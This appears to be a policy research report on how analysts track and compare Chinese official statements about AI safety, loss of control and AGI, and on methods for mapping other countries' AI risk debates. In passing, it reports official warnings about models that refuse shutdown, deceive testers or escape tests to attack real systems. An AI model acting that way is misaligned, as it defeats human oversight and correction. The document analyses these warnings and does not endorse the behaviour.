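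A general AI law would be stronger evidence, but its prospects are uncertain. *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on AI legislation. In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader law, according to another version of the Reuters article in The Straits Times. But two articles in state media in April had argued against a single law, one of them because conditions were "not ripe". Concordia AI reported these articles alongside a surge of proposals from legal scholars. A tracker that recorded only Sun's remark could greatly overstate how close a law is.

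Sun was also speaking to foreigners, and the second objection is that officials may talk about AI safety abroad because it makes China look responsible. Yaqiu Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) describes a gap between what China says about global AI governance and what it will sign. In September 2024, China refused to endorse a blueprint for military AI backed by dozens of countries. Early in 2026, it stayed out of a joint declaration at the next summit in the series. The United States also stayed out of the declaration, and neither text was mainly about AI escaping control, so these cases show only that China's general support for cooperation doesn't predict whether it will sign a particular agreement.

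The suspicion that these statements are diplomacy is hardest to dismiss for China's two most senior leaders, Xi Jinping and Li Qiang. Both of their explicit warnings about loss of control came at international events, Li's at a World Economic Forum meeting and Xi's at the World AI Conference. The top leadership's major texts for domestic readers, such as the Five-Year Plan, don't contain an equally clear warning. The suspicion is much weaker for lower-level documents. The May policy sets out what Chinese regulators and companies should work on, and TC260 writes its Frameworks mainly for Chinese developers, so diplomacy can't explain why those texts mention loss of control.

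### Is "safety" mostly political control?

China Media Project makes the more basic objection that the party's definition of AI safety puts political control first, and that foreigners who hear officials promise "safe" AI are therefore wrong to assume they share a goal. It disputes the belief, which it attributes to Jack Clark of Anthropic among others, that China cares about the same safety risks as Western developers.

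Its best evidence is about enforcement. Before companies can legally launch a model in China, they must file it with the CAC and meet the CAC's standards. A body that helped draft the 2025 standards also helped write a set of sample test questions. These treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and the democratisation of Taiwan as "undermining national unity".

China Media Project also tested three chatbots by asking in English for exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek suggested no programmes and praised the government's work. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, but also promoted government initiatives. When asked about the democratisation process in Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that any such process existed.

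The party stated a concern, officials turned it into standards, companies had to file their models, and the models' answers changed, though the evidence for that last step is only a few questions put to three models. The loss-of-control warnings haven't gone through all of these steps. In another example, from 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its generative AI rules, according to CNA. The government was willing to hold back products until it had rules for their output.

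None of this shows that the newer warnings are empty. A regulator can test both a model's answers about Taiwan and whether the model resists shutdown. China Media Project published its criticism in 2025, before the policy on agents. In *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026), MLex expects the mandatory standard to extend regulation beyond content moderation and training data to systems that act on their own, so the standard will also be a fair test of the criticism.

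People who visited the same conference in July 2026 disagreed about how much had changed. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin reports that contacts close to the regulators still defined safety as security and control of information. He heard little about weapons misuse and found loss of control largely missing from companies' priorities. Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and described a growing network of laboratories, institutes and standards bodies that study frontier risks.

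Both accounts can be right, because Graylin concentrates on what regulators enforce and what companies do, while Triolo looks mainly at research and institutions. Triolo also acknowledges that the Shanghai AI Lab has the skills to test advanced models, but that there is little public evidence it can demand access to a company's model before release. This supports Graylin's caution.

CNA quotes Brian Tse of Concordia AI as saying that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. This is a good reply to sceptics who think the Chinese discussion is only about censorship. It is less helpful for forecasting what the government will do, because ranking determines which risks get staff, money and binding rules. Tse was also talking about experts, whose agreement doesn't commit the officials who write the rules.

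### Loss of control and the slowdown that China rejected

Within about two weeks in September 2026, Chinese officials warned about AI escaping control and dismissed an American call to slow its development. This is hard to explain as a change of mind, because TC260 published Framework 3.0, which includes examples of models that refuse to shut down, on the same Monday that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun complained about fear-mongering.

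| Date | Speaker or issuer | Danger | Response they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Wang Lihong, CAC | Models that escape tests and attack real systems | Vigilance; an end to "technological hegemony" |
| 13 September | Chen Yixin, state security minister | Subversion, cyberattacks, spying | A national monitoring platform; faster legislation |
| 14 September | TC260 | Deceptive models; export controls that cut off supplies | Testing, limited permissions, human approval |
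| 14 September | Guo Jiakun | "Vicious competition" between countries | Open and inclusive development |
| 15 September | Guo Jiakun | AI "getting out of control" | Stronger safeguards, promptly |

The last column shows that officials asked for monitoring, testing and safeguards, but did not ask developers to slow down in any of these passages. A tracker that recorded only the dangers would show many warnings and leave out what officials wanted done about them. Its readers might then expect China to welcome a slowdown, since the Americans who proposed one were warning about some of the same things.

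A reader who saw only Guo's first reply could just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that China doesn't take the risk seriously, a view that Trivium China disputes.

The exact proposal also matters. Dario Amodei's essay combined a global slowdown with continued restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, but also that slowing down globally would require China's cooperation. In the same article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

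According to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, a single question to Guo covered both the calls to slow down and Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security. Guo's answer didn't mention the pace of development. It is good evidence that the ministry disliked a slowdown combined with the chip restrictions, but weaker evidence of how the ministry would respond to a slowdown without them.

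The summit between Xi and Donald Trump later that month is better evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* reports that the two countries set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, but did not agree to slow down. Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. A tracker shouldn't file his post as a Chinese official statement, because Trump isn't a Chinese official and had his own reasons to claim agreement.

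China also has a strategic reason to refuse a slowdown. An opinion piece in The Brussels Times, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), argues that a slowdown would freeze the race while America still leads. China is narrowing the gap in advanced models and adding electricity supply much faster, so it has more to gain from continuing. This would be true even if Xi were very worried about loss of control.

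Framework 3.0 shows how closely officials can combine the two concerns. OhmyNews points out that TC260 lists supply disruption caused by other countries' export controls as an "inherent" security risk of AI. The document therefore contains both a warning about models deceiving their testers and a complaint about American policy. A foreign reader who counts only the warning will expect more common ground than there is.

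Trackers could avoid much of this confusion by adding three fields: the response a speaker supports, the response they reject, and the proposal they were answering. The proposal matters because spokespeople often comment only when a journalist asks. The label "rejects a slowdown" also needs to be more precise, because refusing this American proposal doesn't mean the Chinese government would refuse every delay. In 2023 it was prepared to delay products for its own reasons.

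### Is China racing to AGI?

Analysts also disagree about whether the government wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as fast as possible. For this question they read development plans instead of warnings, but they still have to infer the government's priorities from official language.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) concludes that AGI is a top priority for the Chinese government. It traces the subject from the 2017 national AI plan and Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo through later local policies. Beijing's city government supported a new institute for general AI in 2020 and promised in 2023 to explore "new paths" towards AGI. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai announced a programme in April 2025. The State Council's "AI+" plan followed that August. The paper argues that research on advanced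 models and the spread of AI through the economy support each other, so a government that promotes applications may still be pursuing AGI.

In the same year, The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* called the story of an escalating race powerful but misleading, because China's strategy puts long-term development goals first. A 2026 article in The Wire China, however, argued after the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, two advanced Chinese models, that people had mistaken Beijing's emphasis on deploying AI for a lack of interest in frontier AI.

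Several decisions about sources and weight produce these different conclusions:

| Decision | AGI looks central if the analyst... | AGI looks less central if the analyst... |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of 通用人工智能 | reads it as AGI | reads it as general-purpose AI |
| Local policies | counts them as signs of national strategy | relies on central documents |
| Texts that don't use the term | includes plans for "frontier" research and agents | requires an explicit mention |
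| Companies | treats executives' ambitions as evidence about the state | keeps them separate |
| Weight | asks whether AGI is a goal | asks how it ranks against other goals |

Jamestown Foundation makes the first choice in nearly every row. It acknowledges that Xi didn't use the term "AGI" in his 2018 speech, but thinks the speech assumed AGI ambitions. It calls the "AI+" plan's targets for agents and foundation models a form of "applied AGI", a label that would cover many products already on sale. It also cites a statement by the head of Alibaba that AGI was certain to arrive as a sign that the party-state considers it attainable. The executive may share the party's view, but Alibaba also has a commercial reason to tell investors that AI has a great future.

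Its dating is also inconsistent. It says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能, but its own quotation from the 2017 plan contains it. If the quotation is accurate, the Five-Year Plan in 2026 was not the first major national document to use the term, so its use there is weaker evidence of a new ambition.

Counting pages can underestimate how much AGI matters to the government. A plan may devote most of its pages to factories and hospitals because there are many of them to cover, even while the government spends heavily on a few laboratories. The 70% adoption target shows that deployment matters a great deal to the State Council, but it doesn't show that research on more general systems matters little.

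The word "race" also implies that the government cares about getting there first. Graylin and colleagues include some evidence against this. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and consider it one long-term goal among several. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, thinks China's commitment to sharing its models implies that it does not believe a lead of a few months would be decisive. But Graylin's evidence is about companies rather than the government, and Loke is interpreting a strategy that also helps China win customers abroad.

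The documents support the claim that Chinese authorities want more general and more capable AI, but they don't show how much else the government would give up to get it first. Its spending would be better evidence of that. If officials had to divide a limited supply of advanced chips between a laboratory training a larger general model and hospitals running existing models, their choice would be more informative than another plan that promises both.

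## How does this compare with the mapping of other countries' AI safety debates?

People who track other countries' AI debates usually have far more to read than those who follow China. Some collect politicians' remarks, while others sort news articles by risk, rank governments or grade companies. These projects differ in their sources, what they count and how they categorise it, so a figure for another country is rarely comparable with one for China.

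### Politicians' words, chosen by campaigners

People at MIRI have compiled lists of statements on AI safety for both China and the United States. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, quotes 14 warnings, mostly from American politicians, under the heading *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* MIRI's October 2026 memo on China has 13 entries. The editors of both lists looked for statements that supported their case, so the similar counts don't mean that the two governments are about equally worried.

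Some of the American quotations are weaker evidence than they look. One politician refuses to vote for "the development of skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, but is largely objecting to a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Another quotation is a question to a witness about whether countries such as China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* attributes it to Representative Jill Tokuda. Part of the remark also appears in a third collection, *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), so adding the lists together would count it three times.

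ControlAI, a campaign group, collects signatures from British politicians. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties support it. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, is leading the effort, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

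Signatures are easier to count than quotations because everyone has endorsed the same words. But ControlAI wrote those words, and the total depends on how many politicians it meets. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI met agreed to support the campaign. If that rate held, twice as many meetings would produce twice as many signatures, even if opinion among the politicians it hadn't met stayed the same. By May 2026, 93 of the roughly 1,400 members of the two houses at Westminster had signed, and most of the others had probably never been asked.

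ControlAI also keeps a long list of quotations from company leaders, researchers, authors and policy experts. The list has no section for elected politicians and includes no Chinese officials. The same sentence about extinction risk, from a joint statement in May 2023, appears separately under Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever and Bill Gates. Chinese officials also repeat agreed texts, and a tracker should treat the repetition the same way for them as for the people on ControlAI's list.

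### Searching a whole legislature

*What Washington Says About AGI* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress. GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they take AGI, how much they worry about a threat to humanity, and how far competition with China drives their views. The whole exercise costs about $300 to run.

About 20 members, less than 4% of the 535 seats, take AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial quotations on AI from 151 members. These two figures give a sense of how common the quoted views are, which the campaigners' lists do not.

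The individual scores are less reliable. The author checked a sample and found them reasonable but "noisy", and another model might well have scored the same members differently, as Semitsu and colleagues found with policy documents. Some labels rest on little evidence. Representative Dan Crenshaw, for example, is labelled "maybe" concerned about safety because he appeared on a podcast with Yudkowsky in 2023. The graphs also leave out the 151 members who were silent on AI, so they don't represent Congress as a whole.

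Several of the 20 members of Congress who take AGI seriously, including Representative Rick Crawford, worry only that China will develop it first. A tracker shouldn't count them among the Americans concerned about loss of control.

### What news coverage measures

Two studies by the same team compare countries using articles from their newspapers and news sites. Both studies used articles published in English between January 2022 and October 2024, and used GPT-4o to summarise the harms in each article and sort them by type.

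Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied articles from six countries, not including China. They found that 12,385 of their initial 31,252 articles described negative effects of AI, and sorted these effects into the seven broad categories of MIT's AI risk taxonomy. The table shows the share of each country's articles that mentioned two of the categories. An article could mention several categories.

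| Country | Malicious actors and misuse | Socioeconomic and environmental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 38.6% | 34.5% |
| United Kingdom | 38.0% | 36.8% |
| Israel | 34.9% | 25.1% |
| India | 34.5% | 28.9% |
| South Africa | 32.5% | 44.6% |
| United States | 31.1% | 37.3% |

The differences in misuse coverage are statistically significant but fairly small, and the category is very broad. In the American sample, right-leaning outlets mentioned misuse most often, in 43.1% of articles. Some of these articles accused the government of using AI to push a left-wing agenda. Left-leaning outlets mentioned misuse in 36.2% of articles, and wrote about AI spreading far-right content. Very few of their articles discussed terrorists getting advice on biological weapons, the kind of misuse that trackers of China look for.

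Loss of control has no category of its own. The category for safety failures and limitations includes both human extinction and a chatbot with weak safeguards, while loss of human autonomy falls under human-computer interaction. The safety category covered 20.0% of American articles and 21.4% of Israeli ones, but those figures don't separate out articles about AI escaping human direction.

The team's larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered 27 countries, including China. It used the AIR 2024 risk categories and added new ones, including existential risk. Of the 16,312 articles that described negative effects, 50.6% mentioned risks to society, such as job losses and political manipulation. Legal and rights-related risks appeared in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.24%.

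The figure for existential risk may be somewhat high. In a test on 1,060 summaries, the model gave that label to about 48, while human coders had given it to 38. The published prompt also mistakenly defines "existential threats" as unequal access to AI technology. The model still found nearly all of the 38, so it probably relied on the category's name rather than its definition. Anyone reusing the prompt would need to correct the definition first.

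China supplied only 549 of the 42,853 articles in the original sample, or 1.3%, and Allaham and colleagues report no separate result for it. They include it in Asia, where nearly half the articles came from India, so the Asian figures are very weak evidence about China.

A larger Chinese sample would still be hard to interpret. Both studies treat the amount of coverage as a sign of what a country's media consider important, and treat journalists as useful sources because they are independent of the companies they cover. In China, the party directs the main news organisations. Suppose that stories about loss of control fell from 10% of AI coverage to 2% in one month. In a country with a free press, the most likely explanation would be that editors had lost interest, but in China officials might have told editors to avoid the subject, perhaps because the officials had become more worried and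 didn't want to alarm the public.

Language is another difficulty, because China's English-language outlets write largely for foreigners. The larger study also removed outlets that a ratings website classed as "questionable", so it may have excluded some state media.

State media are more useful as a record of what officials want to publicise. A researcher could compare many news summaries, such as CCTV's summary of Framework 3.0, with the original documents to see which risks officials regularly leave out of the news.

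### Rankings of governments

Stanford University's annual AI Index counts mentions of AI in the records of national legislatures. The 2025 edition found 1,889 mentions across 75 countries in 2024, about a fifth more than in 2023. The count measures attention to AI in general, so a speech welcoming a new data centre counts as much as a warning about bioweapons.

This count works poorly for China because the National People's Congress meets in full only once a year and doesn't publish complete records of its debates. For the 2022 edition, the Stanford team therefore searched only the Premier's annual work report. This meant the Chinese total depended on how one speech was drafted, whereas the British total can rise whenever any of hundreds of members mentions AI.

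The AGILE Index, produced by a Chinese-led team under Yi Zeng, ranks governments on AI governance, including safety. Its 2025 edition covers 40 countries and combines 43 indicators under four headings: AI development, the environment for governance, the tools a government has, and how well those tools work. The indicators are mostly facts about countries rather than statements by their leaders, which makes them easier to compare. But a combined score can hide large differences. If one country scored 90 for development and 50 for safety measures, and another scored the reverse, both would average 70.

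Yi Zeng is also a leading member of CnAISDA, so he helps score a country he represents abroad. That is a reason to check the separate indicators to see whether China's position depends on how the team weighted them, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong.

Other databases, such as MIT's map of AGORA's documents, compare policies without ranking countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a Policy Navigator that OECD experts and official contact points in each country help to update. Users can see who submitted each entry, which is useful because governments have a reason to submit policies that make them look good.

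### Grading companies on what their leaders say

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign organisation that wants a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, grades AI companies on their safety practices. One indicator covers how openly companies and their leaders talk about extreme risks. For this, the institute collects interviews, blog posts, testimony and signatures, and writes a short verdict on each company. By mid-2025, Anthropic was warning about such risks "regularly", Meta rarely did, and DeepSeek's leaders didn't discuss them at all.

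This scheme improves on most lists of official statements by assessing every company on the same question and by recording silence. But silence can have different causes. The institute notes that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. A low grade for DeepSeek could therefore reflect those instructions as much as its leaders' opinions. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, speaks about AI often and has chosen to play down existential risk.

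Later in 2025 the institute reported that DeepSeek's staff were increasingly engaging with existential risks. Its main example was the researcher Chen Deli, who warned at a state-backed conference that AI would eventually free people from work and shake society "to its core". His prediction was about jobs, not human extinction or loss of control. The institute also noted that the head of Z.ai had signed the institute's own statement against superintelligence. Signing is a public commitment, but counting signatures would miss a company that shared the concern and disliked the proposed ban.

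The indicator covers companies, so it can't be used to measure Chinese official opinion. But it is a useful model for doing so, because an organisation tracking official opinion could ask the same question about every ministry each year and publish the result even when it found nothing.

### A Premier's speech filed as a hazard

The OECD's incident monitor was designed to track AI incidents, but it also takes in official speech. It uses AI to sort news reports into incidents, where an AI system has caused harm, and hazards, where one could plausibly do so. Reports about responses to earlier events are classed as "complementary information", and the rest as unrelated.

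When Li Qiang warned in June 2026 that humanity could end up "losing control" of AI, the monitor labelled the speech an "AI hazard". According to the AI-written explanation, Li discussed possible future harm, nobody had yet been hurt, and the report wasn't mainly about an earlier incident. The explanation follows the rules fairly well, but the rules have no category for a politician's warning, so it gets the same label as a flaw in a hospital's diagnostic software would.

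If somebody uses the database to compare countries, the mistake could make the country with the more cautious leader look more dangerous. For example, a Premier who gave ten speeches about AI risk could add ten hazards to the list, while one who never mentioned the subject would add none.

The other tags also describe the speech poorly. The monitor lists economic harm, harm to the public interest and harm to rights, with workers and the general public as those affected. None of the harm tags covers loss of control, although the summary includes Li's words on it. A tracker could still use the monitor to find news of speeches, as long as it ignored the labels and looked for the Chinese text.

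### Why equal counts don't mean equal concern

The tools differ on all four points that matter for a comparison with China.

| Tool | Source | What it counts | Categories | Can it compare China with others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's two lists | Politicians, officials, scholars | Quotations | None | No; chosen to support a case |
| ControlAI's statement | UK parliamentarians | Signatures | One shared position | No |
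| *What Washington Says About AGI* | Members of Congress | People | Three scores | No; US only |
| Six-country news study | English-language news | Articles | Seven kinds of risk | No; China absent |
| 27-country news study | English-language news | Articles | Six kinds of risk | No; no separate Chinese result |
| Stanford count | Legislative records | Mentions of AI | None | Poorly; one Chinese document in 2022 |
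| AGILE Index | Many national indicators | Countries | Four headings | Yes, on governance more than speech |
| Future of Life Institute | Company leaders' words | Companies | Grades | Only for companies |
| OECD incident monitor | News reports | Events | Incident, hazard and others | No; misfiles speeches |

Better categories wouldn't fully solve the problem, because official speech works differently in the two systems. American legislators disagree in public and bring up whatever interests them. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, on Representative Dave Min's website, describes a 2026 gathering where James Walkinshaw was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons asked about pornographic images of real people, and Yassamin Ansari raised energy use and the role of AI in the war with Iran. John McGuire worried that an AI system might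 stop American forces from killing an enemy because it had reached a "moral" conclusion, which could count as a concern about loss of control even though he feared the system would be too scrupulous.

Chinese leaders rarely debate AI safety in public, and lower bodies repeat their wording. Suppose a tracker finds 20 warnings about loss of control in the United States and 20 in China. The American warnings might come from 20 members of Congress who each decided to speak, while hundreds of others said nothing or disagreed. The Chinese warnings might be one sentence from Xi and 19 documents that copied it. The American count would show that a small minority was worried, while the Chinese count would show that the leadership had approved a warning, but very little about how many officials privately agreed with it.

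A single Chinese entry can also matter much more than a single American one. Rebecca Arcesati notes in DigiChina's forum that Xi had warned about loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, while discussing future technologies in general. Counting this as a statement about AI would make Xi's first known warning six months earlier, whereas a similar decision about a member of Congress would change a total by one.

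Dividing by the number of speakers helps with the American figures but not much with the Chinese ones. The Politburo has only about two dozen members, and most of them have no reason to speak publicly about AI. A member who says nothing may be leaving the subject to Xi, whereas silence from a member of Congress most likely reflects a lack of interest.

### Comparing speeches from the same occasion

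A fairer method is to compare what governments say on the same occasion. Every September, countries speak at the United Nations General Debate, under similar time limits and to the same audience. One online compilation of passages on AI from the 2023 debate covers 24 delegations and the Secretary-General, António Guterres. He recalled that when he raised AI there in 2017, only two other leaders had mentioned it.

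| Speaker in 2023 | Misuse | Loss of control | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han Zheng, Vice President of China | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A widely accepted framework, led by the UN |
| Joe Biden, US President | AI as a weapon of oppression | People must govern AI, not the reverse | Safety before release; work with other countries, including competitors |
| Oliver Dowden, UK Deputy Prime Minister | Cyberattacks; threats to biosecurity | "Losing control of the machines themselves" | Shared understanding, through a summit in Britain |
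| Benjamin Netanyahu, Israeli Prime Minister | Crime and hacking | Machines could eventually control humans | Joint action by leading countries |
| Robert Abela, Maltese Prime Minister | Fake news and crime not discussed | Dismissed headlines about machines taking over | Global cooperation and public benefits |

China seems much less worried than Britain or Israel if judged by this debate alone, but two months earlier its ambassador Zhang Jun had told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that countries must prevent risks beyond human control. Zhang was speaking at a meeting about AI, while Han's speech covered China's whole foreign policy and had one sentence on AI. Dowden also had a particular reason to discuss AI at length, because Britain was about to host the first AI Safety Summit.

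Comparing countries' statements from one shared occasion is therefore not enough. A tracker could combine each year's General Debate with Security Council meetings on AI and the national speeches at AI summits. Joint declarations are less useful for this because all the signatories appear to hold the same view.

The tracker should choose the meetings before reading the speeches and include every delegation, even those that didn't mention AI. Coders should work from the full text in the original language and record the speaker's rank and how much of the speech was about AI. A second coder could work from copies without the country's name, although some speeches would be easy to recognise.

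UN speeches show only what governments want foreigners to hear. To compare domestic policy, it would be better to use documents that serve similar purposes, such as TC260's Framework and NIST's voluntary AI risk guidance. Siddiqui and colleagues have shown that researchers can apply one codebook to Chinese and American texts. The next step would be to pair the texts by type, so that researchers compare a Chinese standard with an American standard rather than with a company's white paper or a president's order.
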